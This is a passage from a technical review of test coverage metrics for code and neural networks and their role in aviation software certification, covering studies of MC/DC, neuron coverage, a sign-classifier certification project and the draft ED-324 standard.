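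Across test suites of all sizes, Kendall's coefficient between coverage and the share of mutants detected was between 0.79 and 0.95. It was always lower among suites of the same size. It fell to about zero for Joda Time, a library that handles dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents.

Part of any such correlation is automatic, because a test cannot detect a defect in a line it never runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore also calculated the share of mutants a suite detected among those in the lines it ran. With suite size fixed, coverage generally had a low correlation with this share and a moderate correlation with the share of all mutants detected. Coverage mostly reflects how much of the code the tests reach, and much less how well they check it.

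Even these reduced correlations are higher than those for neural networks. In the study by Chen, Yan and colleagues, no neural metric had a correlation above 0.20 with errors in suites of 1,000 natural inputs. They used Spearman's coefficient, which usually gives larger values than Kendall's for the same data, so the choice of coefficient does not explain the gap. The kind of fault might explain it, since the code coverage study counted planted defects and the neural network study counted natural errors.

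Inozemtseva and Holmes also found that stricter criteria predicted fault finding no better than statement coverage. The strictest they tried was modified condition coverage, which they described as very similar to MC/DC. They concluded that aviation's MC/DC requirement "may increase expenses without necessarily increasing quality".

This conclusion goes further than their evidence. The developers' full suites achieved only 9% to 70% modified condition coverage, so random subsets of them cannot have achieved more. Some of the earlier studies they review found that fault detection improves mainly at high levels of coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that a benefit appearing only above 90% is of no use to most developers, who never reach that level, but developers of Level A aircraft software have to reach full coverage.

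### More favourable results

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reached a more positive conclusion in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, a paper at the same conference. They compared test suites across a large number of open-source projects instead of sampling many suites from a few. Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants detected better than block, branch or path coverage did. They argue that developers seldom choose between suites and usually want to know whether the one they have is good enough. Aviation authorities face much the same question when they certify software.

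Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes worked with Chen and others on *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), which tried to resolve the contradiction. The paper objects to comparing only suites of equal size, because doing so can hide some of the benefit of a coverage goal. When that goal leads a developer to write a test for an untested branch, the new test raises coverage, makes the suite larger and may expose a fault. Developers also don't write tests to reach a particular number of them. The paper's statistical objections are less relevant here, because they mainly concern a study that recorded only whether a suite detected one particular fault.

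Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from open-source Java programs. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it raised coverage, stopping when no coverage goals remained. They repeated this 100 times per fault. On average, these suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size.

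This is good evidence that coverage helps to choose tests, but full coverage still left many faults undetected. Cutting a suite that detected a fault down to a smaller one with full coverage often left the fault undetected, because some of the discarded tests were the ones that exposed it, even though they added nothing to coverage.

Their objection to fixed sizes applies less to neural networks, because a developer may well set aside a fixed number of images for testing. Their experiment could still be a model for the comparison on natural images that the neuron coverage experiments left out.

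A benefit from code coverage is harder to show in released software. Kochhar and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between a project's coverage and the number of bugs reported after release, as summarised in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026). This result is hard to interpret because teams may test their riskiest code most heavily. In *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction*, Schulte, Fraser and Herbold (2026) still describe the effect of coverage as disputed. They have registered a plan to estimate it in 20 JavaScript and TypeScript projects, adjusting for differences in the changes, developers and code reviews.

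### MC/DC on a satellite

Little of this research concerns MC/DC itself. An exception is Dupuy and Leveson (2000), *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*. HETE-2 was a small satellite built at MIT to study gamma-ray bursts. Its attitude control software, about 6,000 lines of C, kept it pointing in the right direction. Dupuy and Leveson tested the software against its specification, then measured MC/DC, then wrote more tests for the gaps, which is the order that aviation guidance prescribes.

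Most of the code they had missed handled errors, such as failed sensors. They could explain the gaps:

- **A missing test.** Nobody had tried the case in which the satellite enters one of its modes with its solar paddles already open. The software handled it correctly.
- **A missing requirement.** The software replaced an implausible reading of the supply voltage with the normal 28 volts, but the specification did not mention this check.
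- **Dead code.** Nothing called a function meant to limit the magnetic torque, because another function already did the job.

Checking the coverage gaps also revealed real faults. In an early version of the program, a variable had the value 1 when the solar paddles were open. The programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so the value with all of them open became 15. Some of the code still checked for 1, so with the paddles open the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's mass distribution. The error was too small to notice in the earlier simulations. Dupuy and Leveson found it because no test had made the condition true. Another new test, with a faulty magnetometer reading, crashed the program.

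MC/DC was only partly responsible for these findings. Dupuy and Leveson found one problem that decision coverage would have missed, but that problem would not have caused any damage. Decision coverage could also have revealed the paddle fault, though they argue that this depended on the decision containing an "or" rather than an "and". Only 11% of the decisions combined several conditions, and the two criteria are the same for the rest.

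Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. The study did not compare this with spending the same time on more ordinary tests, so it shows that coverage analysis found important faults but not that it was the most efficient way to find them.

### Tests generated only to satisfy MC/DC

Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) made such a comparison in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, using seven critical systems: four from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a shuttle docking with the space station, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They planted 250 faults in each system and removed those they could show to be harmless.

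They produced tests in two ways. In the first, a program searched for inputs that would satisfy each MC/DC requirement. In the second, they generated random tests and kept a subset with the same MC/DC coverage as the whole set. They compared each kind of suite with purely random suites of the same size. The table gives the median share of planted faults that the tests detected by checking the system's outputs:

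| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same size | Random, selected for MC/DC | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 76.6% |
| Cockpit display, first part | 18.6% | 36.0% | 34.7% | 34.3% |
| Cockpit display, second part | 79.8% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
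| Infusion pump, manager | 31.6% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 15.0% | 14.6% |

On all four avionics systems, the tests generated for MC/DC detected fewer faults than random tests. The most striking case is the first part of the cockpit display, where the generated tests achieved 100% MC/DC but detected less than a fifth of the faults. The generated tests did much better on the three non-avionics systems, where much of the behaviour occurs only under very specific conditions that random inputs rarely meet.

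Gay and colleagues attribute the poor results to how the program generates tests. It does just enough to satisfy each requirement, so the tests are short and leave most inputs at their default values. A fault may then produce a wrong value inside the system that never affects an output. When they also checked the cockpit display's internal values, the same tests detected 88.6% of the faults. A stricter criterion, observable MC/DC, requires the effect of each condition to reach a value the tester checks. Tests generated for it detected 90.5% of the display's faults from the outputs alone, though random suites of equal size detected 83.5%.

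Sign-sign coverage has the same weakness, because the change in the decision neuron need not affect the network's answer.

Selecting random tests for their coverage gave better results on the avionics systems, but only by up to 5.3 percentage points. Gay and colleagues conclude that coverage is useful as a supplement to another way of testing but risky as a target. Harel-Canada and colleagues give a similar warning about generating tests to raise neuron coverage, so this danger is not a reason to treat networks differently from code.

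The danger is more practical now that language models can write tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods. Coverage was useful for comparing the models when they worked from correct code and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes. It was unreliable when the code already contained the bug, which certification has to allow for. This supports the aviation rule that tests must come from the requirements.

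### Unexecuted code and inactive neurons

The case for code coverage in aviation therefore depends less on the score than on what engineers can do about code that the tests missed. On HETE-2, they could read the unexecuted lines, work out when those lines would run and decide what the satellite should do in that case. The question for neuron coverage is whether engineers can do the same with a neuron that no test has activated.

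If no test turns a neuron on, the weights leading out of it are untested, just like a line of code that never ran. In the invented network from earlier sections, the neuron n₅ is on only when the reading y is greater than x. Test 1, with readings of 9 and 3, leaves n₅ off, so its output is 0 and the network multiplies every weight leading out of it by 0. Test 1 would therefore give the same result whatever values those weights had.

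This argument works for ReLU neurons with a threshold of 0. At a threshold of 0.75, a neuron with an output of 0.5 counts as uncovered even though the test used its outgoing weights. A sigmoid neuron never outputs exactly 0, so every test uses its outgoing weights to some extent.

The harder step is finding out what behaviour the untested weights belong to. This is easy for n₅, but a neuron in an image network may combine thousands of values. The engineer can look up the training images that turned the neuron on. If they all show a runway at dusk, and the operational design domain includes dusk, a test is missing, and the engineer can write it from the stated conditions instead of from the neuron. If the images have nothing recognisable in common, the engineer knows that some weights are untested but not which requirement they serve, or whether a requirement is missing.

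### Neurons that never activate

Some neurons may also stay off for all the training data. Training changes each weight according to its effect on the network's error, and the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron don't affect the error while the neuron is off. Once a neuron is off for every training input, the error therefore no longer leads to changes in its weights. Deleting the neuron would not change the network's output on any of those inputs, so it resembles dead code, but to justify removing it, an engineer would have to show that no valid input can turn it on.

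For a neuron in the first layer, this can be a short calculation. If each input xᵢ lies between lowᵢ and highᵢ, the largest possible sum is

b + sum over the inputs of max(wᵢ × lowᵢ, wᵢ × highᵢ)

Suppose the invented network had another first-layer neuron, n₆ = max(0, x − y − 12), with both readings between 0 and 10. Its largest possible sum is −12 + 10 + 0 = −2, so it can never turn on, and an engineer could delete it without affecting any valid result. In deeper layers the inputs depend on one another, so this calculation gives only an upper limit. If that limit is above zero, the engineer needs a solver like the one Cheng and colleagues used for their motorway network to find out whether the neuron can turn on.

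A faulty sensor could still turn n₆ on, for example with readings of 14 and 1. Programmers wrote much of the unexecuted code on HETE-2 to handle faulty readings, but nobody designed n₆ to do that. If all the training readings were valid, its effect on the output when a sensor fails is accidental. Deleting n₆ would at least remove one unintended influence.

This kind of proof works much better for networks that take a few sensor readings than for networks that process camera images. An engineer can state the permitted range of each pixel, but most combinations of pixel values within those ranges are meaningless noise, and some may activate a neuron that no real photograph would. To prove that the neuron is useless, the engineer would need a mathematical description of every valid runway image, which nobody has.

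## What aviation projects and standards have done about coverage

Dmitriev and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, have twice worked through DO-178C's objectives for a neural network in a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. They describe three versions of the system and have built the first two. The first reads signs out to the pilot, who can see them anyway, so it needs only design assurance level (DAL) D. The second warns the crew about signs such as "do not enter" and can brake the aircraft, so it needs DAL C. The third helps to control an aircraft that taxis by itself, so it needs DAL B or A.

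### Level D: coverage of the requirements

At level D, tests need to cover only the high-level requirements, which state what the software should do. From level C upwards, tests must also cover the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, use this difference to avoid the coverage problem. They treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, because it consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can turn directly into code. They took the idea from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, where a design model can play the same role. At level D, developers then don't have to show that tests cover the network.

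Dmitriev and colleagues also explain why this would not be enough at level C, where tests would have to cover the low-level requirements. They call this objective unachievable because those requirements would be expressed in the network's weights, and nobody can say which function a weight serves or which test covers it. They call structural coverage achievable but unrepresentative, since a single random input can run all the code, as Pei and colleagues had reported. Developers would need some other way to detect unintended functions.

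For the level D system, Dmitriev and colleagues generated 500 pictures of signs with a flight simulator and kept 30% for testing. They added about 50 frames from real cockpit videos, enough to have at least one for each requirement. Some tests were deliberately abnormal, with poor light or objects that carried text but were not airport signs. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, and reviewers confirmed that every requirement had suitable tests. This review was the only coverage analysis they did, and it is all that DO-178C requires at level D.

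At first the network did worse on the test images than on the images used to tune it. Dmitriev and colleagues found two common causes of the failures, which were too few training images for some condition and inaccurate positions for the signs in the simulated data. They corrected these and repeated the process until average precision exceeded 99%, against a requirement of 95%. The final figure is probably optimistic, because they kept changing the training data until the tests passed. But they could trace failures to particular problems in the data without examining any neurons, which experiments on neuron coverage have rarely done.

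### Level C: a second network instead of a coverage measurement

DO-178C adds three coverage objectives at level C. Besides statement coverage and coverage of the low-level requirements, tests must cover the ways in which software components exchange data and control one another, known as data coupling and control coupling. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, upgraded the system to level C without measuring any of the three:

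| Coverage objective added at level C | How the project dealt with it |
|---|---|
| Low-level requirements | no measurement, on the grounds that no relevant metric exists for the network; justified by a second network and a monitor |
| Statements | no measurement, on the grounds that the result would not be representative; justified in the same way |
| Data coupling and control coupling | achievable with ordinary methods, but outside a study that left out the source code |

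They had earlier listed neuron coverage and boundary coverage among the possible solutions for levels above D, but they thought both needed more work to establish how dependable each was and which assurance level it would suit. By the time of the level C study, they saw no relevant metric for the network, and they report no experiment with either candidate.

Their alternative was redundancy. The original network, a YOLOv2 detector written in MATLAB, now runs alongside a Faster R-CNN detector written in Python. YOLOv2 finds and classifies signs in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain a sign and then classifies them. Different people developed the two, and they trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the results. It passes on the first network's answer only if both networks report the same class of sign in roughly the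 same place, which it judges by

IoU = (area that both boxes share) / (total area that the two boxes cover)

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". If the result is below 0.32, the monitor marks the output as invalid. This is a lenient limit. Two boxes of equal size can be half a box-width apart and still pass, since they then share a third of their combined area.

Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. That target limits how often the monitor rejects an answer, but it does not show how many wrong answers the monitor stops, which they do not report. They may have had too few errors to count, because the second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images. They also report a mean IoU of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.54, which is a mistake because the standard deviation of values between 0 and 1 with that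 mean cannot exceed 0.47.

A monitor can limit the harm from a fault that testing missed, which a coverage report cannot do. But it does not help engineers find what they forgot to test, and it cannot catch an error that both networks make. The different designs and simulators make shared errors less likely, but both sets of images had to meet the same data requirements. If those requirements left out a condition, such as low sun shining into the camera, neither network may have learned to handle it.

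In principle, redundancy avoids the coverage problem, because each network needs only level D for the combination to reach level C, and level D has no structural coverage objective. It is uncertain whether the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would accept this. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA currently allows no reduction in level merely because a machine learning component is part of a larger system. A developer could argue that the second network and the monitor justify the reduction, but would have to persuade the agency.

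The project did measure one kind of coverage, that of the data requirements. The requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance to the sign, camera height and sideways camera offset. Engineers tagged every image with the conditions it showed, and a program charted the number of images for each condition. An empty bar in the chart means that a condition, such as fog, has no images and someone has to make some.

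The chart is less informative about combinations of conditions. The 20 conditions can combine in 1,296 ways. Even if each of the 500 simulator images from the level D study showed a different combination, they would cover only 39% of the total. A set of images could therefore include fog, dusk and every distance without including a distant sign in fog at dusk.

Dmitriev and colleagues report that they met 14 of 23 objectives directly, covered four by testing the network instead of the final program, and justified five by redundancy, although their detailed list shows only four in the last group. Two of these are the coverage objectives in the table above, and the other two concern tracing the design to the requirements. The list is good evidence of which objectives are difficult for a neural network, but no authority has ruled on the solution, because the system was never a candidate for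 approval.

### When a single test gives 100% coverage

In a paper presented at the European Rotorcraft Forum, Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, write that for a neural network, "100% coverage can be obtained with a single test case". This is true of the classical metrics they were discussing, such as statement coverage, when applied to the code that runs the network. They say this is because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. More accurately, every input runs the code that calculates each neuron, but a ReLU neuron that is off contributes nothing to the result.

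The statement is false for metrics that count neurons. Sign-sign coverage is always zero after one test, because it compares two. Even thousands of tests can leave large gaps, as Usman and colleagues found with TinyTaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centre line. They ran its full set of 7,386 test images. These are some of their results, with those for LeNet-5, a digit recogniser, on 10,000 test images:

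| Metric | TinyTaxiNet | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0 | 67.7% | 96.1% |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 52.9% | 67.1% |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 62.4% | 90.7% |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 43.5% | 59.1% |
| Strong activation | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Sign-sign | 27.6% | 10.6% |
| Value-value | 46.9% | 15.2% |

The neuron coverage (NC) figures for TinyTaxiNet are all multiples of 1/34, so the tool evidently counted 34 neurons, of which the tests activated 23. The sign-sign figure is consistent with 53 covered pairs out of 192.

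Usman and colleagues concluded from the low scores that the tests might not have exercised the network's behaviour sufficiently, and suggested that the simulator's images had not produced a wide enough range of neuron values. But the 11 silent neurons may account for most of the difference in k-multisection coverage, because a neuron that always outputs 0 can reach at most one of its ten sections. Depending on whether the silent neurons each reached one section or none, the other 23 neurons covered between 87% and 92% of theirs. The three digit recognisers in the same study scored between 85% and 95%, so excluding the silent neurons, the tests of TinyTaxiNet look about as thorough as theirs.

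The first step would be to check whether those 11 neurons ever switched on during training, which would help distinguish missing runway images from useless neurons. TinyTaxiNet's input image is only 8 by 16 pixels, and 11 neurons are few enough to examine one by one.

### A forecast that structural metrics would enter certification

Two of the six people who wrote that overview work at NASA Ames. Usman and colleagues expected structural metrics to be "more likely to be integrated in certification procedures" than other measures, such as surprise coverage, because they are popular and resemble the established metrics for ordinary software. That is a prediction about what authorities would find familiar, and the paper's own experiments give less reason to favor using structural metrics in certification.

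One experiment replaced between 1% and 10% of 1,000 ordinary MNIST digits with adversarial images made with the strongest of five settings of the fast gradient sign method. Every test set contained 1,000 images, so an increase in coverage could not come from a larger suite. Ten of the 14 versions of the metrics rose as the adversarial share grew. The exceptions were value-value coverage and NC at three of its four thresholds.

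A second experiment used a network with a backdoor. An attacker had put a small white square in the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images so that the network would call any digit with the square a 7. A tester would want to know whether a test suite could reveal this backdoor. When Usman and colleagues added images with the square to the test set, coverage rose on only five of the 14 versions: boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, both versions of k-multisection coverage and one version of top-k coverage. NC and the four counterparts of MC/DC hardly changed, and some fell slightly. Sign-sign coverage was 0% with and without the poisoned images.

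These results show the direction of each change but not its size. For each metric, Usman and colleagues divided the change in coverage by the difference between the largest and smallest changes they saw for it. A metric that rose steadily by 0.01 percentage points would therefore end with the same score of 1 as one that rose by 20 points.

The number of images reaching each region was more revealing. No out-of-range region received more than about one image from the ordinary digits, but one received about 65 when 10% of the images were poisoned. The coverage score hardly reflects this, because it counts a region once however many images reach it. Dmitriev and colleagues suggested recording each neuron's range on normal inputs and then, in flight, treating a neuron outside its range as a sign of an abnormal input. They warned that this would need a careful choice of layers and probably a combination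 of many neurons. This use of the ranges would not depend on boundary coverage being a good measure of testing.

Accuracy responded more clearly than most of the coverage metrics. It fell from 98.2% to 88.5% as the adversarial share rose to 10%, and from 98.5% to 89.6% with the poisoned images. Testers need labels to calculate accuracy, but aircraft developers need to know the right answers anyway to compare the software with its requirements. Usman and colleagues concluded that many structural metrics are insensitive to a test suite's variety and its ability to detect defects. They planned to develop new metrics whose coverage items would have a meaning people could understand.

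### What the authorities ask for

The most direct comparison of EASA's guidance with DO-178C comes from work on the level C sign classifier. Dmitriev and colleagues looked for a counterpart to each DO-178C objective in EASA's 2023 guidance for machine learning. They found one for coverage of data and control coupling, in an objective on implementing the model, but none for statement coverage or test coverage of low-level requirements. They described some other missing counterparts as potential gaps in the guidance, but not these two.

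EASA had prepared that guidance partly through joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. Their second report, by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describes a "W-shaped" development process. Ordinary aircraft development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The W adds a second V for learning:

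1. Engineers write requirements for the network and collect data that meet them.
2. They choose the design and the performance measures, then train the network.
3. They evaluate the trained network on separate test data and study its failures.
4. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as well, runs fast enough and fits in memory.
5. They verify independently that the data were complete and representative, and that everyone used them correctly.

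Like part of structural coverage analysis, the last step can reveal that the tests left something out. But engineers look for gaps in the data rather than in the network. Cima and colleagues' outline of the process does not include a step for measuring which neurons the tests have activated.

EASA issued a further version of its guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2, in March 2024. It describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives, not yet definitive guidance. EASA lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges, which is close to the second official purpose of structural coverage in DO-178C. For this and related aims, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to measure performance on independent data, test robustness to small changes and unusual conditions, and document how complete and correct the data are. It also expects them to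 calculate a limit on how much worse the network might perform on new inputs than on those already tested. A research project called MLEAP is investigating how to calculate such limits in practice.

Binding rules are still being developed. According to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Unmanned Airspace reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds further techniques and more autonomous systems.

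In a 2026 paper for aviation regulators, EASA summarised the evidence it expects from developers: defined requirements, verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring, version control, and checks on the quality and representativeness of data. The summary does not include structural coverage of the network. This is consistent with the comparison by Dmitriev and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence because a summary can leave out a detailed technique.

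The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has preferred to learn from individual projects. One of them is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces a slower conventional calculation. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data, training method and test results. The FAA then approved a document that sets out how such evidence can satisfy its rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, regard the project as proof that a neural network can get through the existing process. The network was at level D, where ordinary software doesn't need structural coverage either, so the project is not a precedent for leaving it out at level C.

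In meetings with the industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics for which it expects developers to set requirements:

- how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones;
- how the network behaves inside and outside its operational design domain;
- the error to expect in use;
- the statistical confidence in the outputs;
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly;
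- whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

An engineer can assess all of these from the network's inputs and outputs. The last is a coverage requirement, but it applies to the input space, like the criterion Cheng and his co-authors proposed in 2018.

### The draft joint standard and its limit at level C

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the US-based standards body SAE International has worked since 2019 on a standard that both authorities could accept. It first published a list of the problems, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Dmitriev and colleagues cite this document for three areas where machine learning is incompatible with existing standards: explaining what a network does, tracing it to requirements, and covering its implementation with tests.

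The standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee presented a draft to the FAA in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The first edition would apply to models that learn from labelled examples and no longer change once they are in service. Developers could use it only if the safety assessment assigns level C or lower.

The draft treats a model and the processing of its data as one unit, the "machine learning constituent", and sets objectives for its requirements, data, training and verification. The committee calls this a performance-based approach, in which safety depends on meeting thresholds for performance and error. Engineers then implement the finished model under the existing standards. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these standards, including DO-178C for software, remain unchanged. A developer at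 level C would therefore presumably still have to measure statement coverage of the code that runs the network, even though this reveals little.

DO-178C requires decision coverage only from level B and MC/DC only at level A. Because its first edition is limited to level C, the committee can publish it without deciding what, if anything, should replace these metrics for a neural network. If the published standard omits sign-sign coverage, this will not mean that the committee examined and rejected it, because ordinary software at level C does not need MC/DC either. Neuron coverage, which Pei and colleagues modelled on statement coverage, would be the relevant metric at level C.

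The limit also excludes the systems for which the question matters most. The version of the sign classifier that helps an aircraft taxi by itself would need level B or A, so its developers could not use the new standard. They could not use EASA's guidance for now either. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept only applications without machine learning at those two levels, and that the committee, which includes people from the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for them.

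Publication of ED-324 has slipped several times. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for 31 December 2025. By August the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot at SAE. EUROCAE invited more comments until mid-September (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still classed the standard as under development. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

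Both authorities had reservations about the draft, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA worried mainly that it would come too late for the new European rules. The FAA objected that it focused on how developers produce a model at the expense of evaluating the finished one. That objection could in principle favour a metric calculated from the finished network, such as neuron coverage, although none of the FAA's six characteristics calls for one. As of August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned a second edition to cover further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, but had not announced an extension to levels A and B.

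## Should certification drop structural coverage for neural networks?

The question here is whether developers should have to report how much of a trained network their tests have exercised. The hand-written code around the network needs a separate answer. The case for dropping the requirement has four premises:

1. A coverage objective earns its place by serving the official purposes of structural coverage. It should give developers and authorities a shared stopping point, help to demonstrate the absence of unintended functions, and show how thorough the requirements-based tests are.
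2. Neuron coverage metrics don't serve these purposes, because neurons do not trace to requirements.
3. The metrics do not reliably predict fault finding or robustness.
4. Other evidence can serve the same purposes.

If all four claims are true, certification can leave out the metrics without losing anything. Each claim can be disputed, and the one about other evidence is the hardest to defend.

### Keeping the objective as a precaution

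A certification authority might want to keep a coverage objective even if nobody could say exactly what it achieved. Tools can measure neuron coverage automatically, and engineers who have to look at inactive neurons might notice something they would otherwise have missed.

Most of the work comes after measuring coverage, when engineers explain the gaps and write tests for them. Much of that work remains valid in ordinary software, because programs usually change a little at a time. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a small change to a network's layers or weights can greatly change the measured coverage and invalidate any earlier analysis. A developer could wait for the final network before explaining its gaps, but if a late test failed and the network had to be retrained, the developer would have to explain the gaps again.

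A required score can also give false reassurance. Byun and colleagues compare two networks, one built mainly from sigmoid neurons and the other from tanh neurons. A sigmoid's output is always above 0, so at a threshold of 0 a single input gives the first network almost 100% neuron coverage. Tanh outputs range from −1 to 1, so the second network scores much lower on the same input, even if it is equally accurate. An authority comparing the two scores would learn which activation function each developer had chosen, but not how well either network had been tested.

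### Can a neuron have a purpose?

The claim that neurons do not trace to requirements would be wrong if each neuron had a recognisable function. Pei and colleagues defended neuron coverage on roughly this ground, citing research that suggests each neuron tends to extract a specific feature of the input independently of other neurons. Yuan and colleagues took nearly the opposite view when they required their own metric to account for correlation between neurons.

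Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, offer a more careful version of the objection. They compare neurons to functions in a program and try to find the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions. Their method passes "relevance" back through the layers from the network's output, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its output multiplied by the weight of its connection.

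The invented alarm network from earlier sections shows how this works. Its alarm depends on n₄ = max(0, n₁ − n₃). With readings of 9 and 3, n₁ is 9, n₂ is 3, n₃ is 6 and n₄ is 3. The relevance of 3 at n₄ divides like this:

- n₁ receives (9 × 1) / 3 × 3 = 9
- n₃ receives (6 × −1) / 3 × 3 = −6
- n₂ receives 0, because it has no connection to n₄

The shares add up to 3, so no relevance is lost. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 counts n₁ and n₂ equally on this input, although n₂ has no effect on the alarm. Gerasimou and colleagues add up relevance over the training data, select the most important neurons, group each one's outputs into clusters, and count how many combinations of clusters the tests reach.

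This is an improvement, because it directs attention to neurons that affect the answer. But it only measures a neuron's influence and doesn't identify the neuron's purpose, as a requirement would. If the report showed that no test had combined a high n₁ with a low n₃, an engineer could work out from the formulas that this combination requires both readings to be high. In an image network, the engineer would know only that some influential neurons had never taken certain values together. There would also be many such gaps, since ten neurons with three clusters each have 59,049 combinations.

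A gap in neuron coverage can be useful even if the total score is not. Usman and colleagues built a tool that colours each neuron from white to red according to how many tests covered it, so that developers can find poorly tested areas or remove neurons that tests never activate. This is realistic for small networks such as TinyTaxiNet, so the premise is too strong for them. It is especially so for small networks that take only a few sensor readings, because engineers can sometimes say exactly when a neuron in them switches on. The premise seems right for large image networks, where there is still no general answer to Byun and colleagues' questions about what an uncovered neuron means and what anyone should do about it.

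### Is code coverage held to a higher standard?

The evidence that neuron coverage metrics predict faults poorly comes from correlation studies and from experiments that deliberately raised coverage. A defender can reply that code coverage also has a mixed record of predicting faults, and that aviation has never required proof that it predicts them. Kim and colleagues go further and argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults differ. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a fault typically covers less code than a full suite of passing tests.

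This reply is partly right. If engineers could use gaps in neuron coverage as they used gaps in the HETE-2 satellite's code coverage, the poor correlations would not be enough to reject neuron coverage. But a developer who says coverage was never meant to predict whether tests find faults can't also cite 95% neuron coverage as evidence of good testing. Only the individual gaps could then be useful, and their value depends on whether anyone can explain them. The two premises about neurons and faults therefore make a much stronger case together than separately.

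Researchers may still find a structural metric with a stable score and coverage gaps that engineers can understand, even though earlier metrics have failed. Yuan and colleagues' NLC was a serious attempt that guides searches for errors well, although its score depends on the order of the tests. The possibility of a better metric is a good reason to fund research and to let developers propose one, but an authority can hardly require a metric that nobody has validated.

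Any fixed target also gives developers a reason to meet it with as little effort as possible. Harel-Canada and colleagues raised neuron coverage by altering images, and many of the altered digits were classified as an 8. In 2021, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* reviewed the main programs for generating tests and found that none of them checked whether its inputs followed the training distribution. DO-178C limits this problem for code by counting only tests based on requirements, and an authority could apply the same rule to networks. The score would then be harder to inflate, but it would probably stay below 100% because valid inputs cannot reach many of the coverage items, and the developer would again have to explain the gaps.

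### Coverage of the operating conditions and the data

The most direct replacement is to measure whether the tests cover the operational design domain (ODD). This serves the third purpose of structural coverage, since it shows what the requirements-based tests have left out.

The engineers of the airport sign classifier counted images for each of its 20 conditions. Such a count can miss gaps in combinations of conditions, but testing all 1,296 full combinations would be a lot of work. Testers can instead use combinatorial interaction testing, a long-established method for ordinary software, to cover every combination of two or three conditions but not every larger one.

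| What the tests must cover | Number of items | Fewest images that could cover them |
|---|---|---|
| Single conditions | 20 | 4 |
| Pairs, such as fog at dusk | 166 | 16 |
| Triples, such as a distant sign in fog at dusk | 732 | 48 |
| Full combinations | 1,296 | 1,296 |

The last column is a lower limit, because each image shows only one of the four kinds of weather and one of the four times of day. A real project would want many images of each combination, since a network may recognize one foggy sign and miss the next. Still, an engineer could read through a list of 732 triples. A triple with no images means that a test is missing, the combination cannot occur, or the ODD is too broad.

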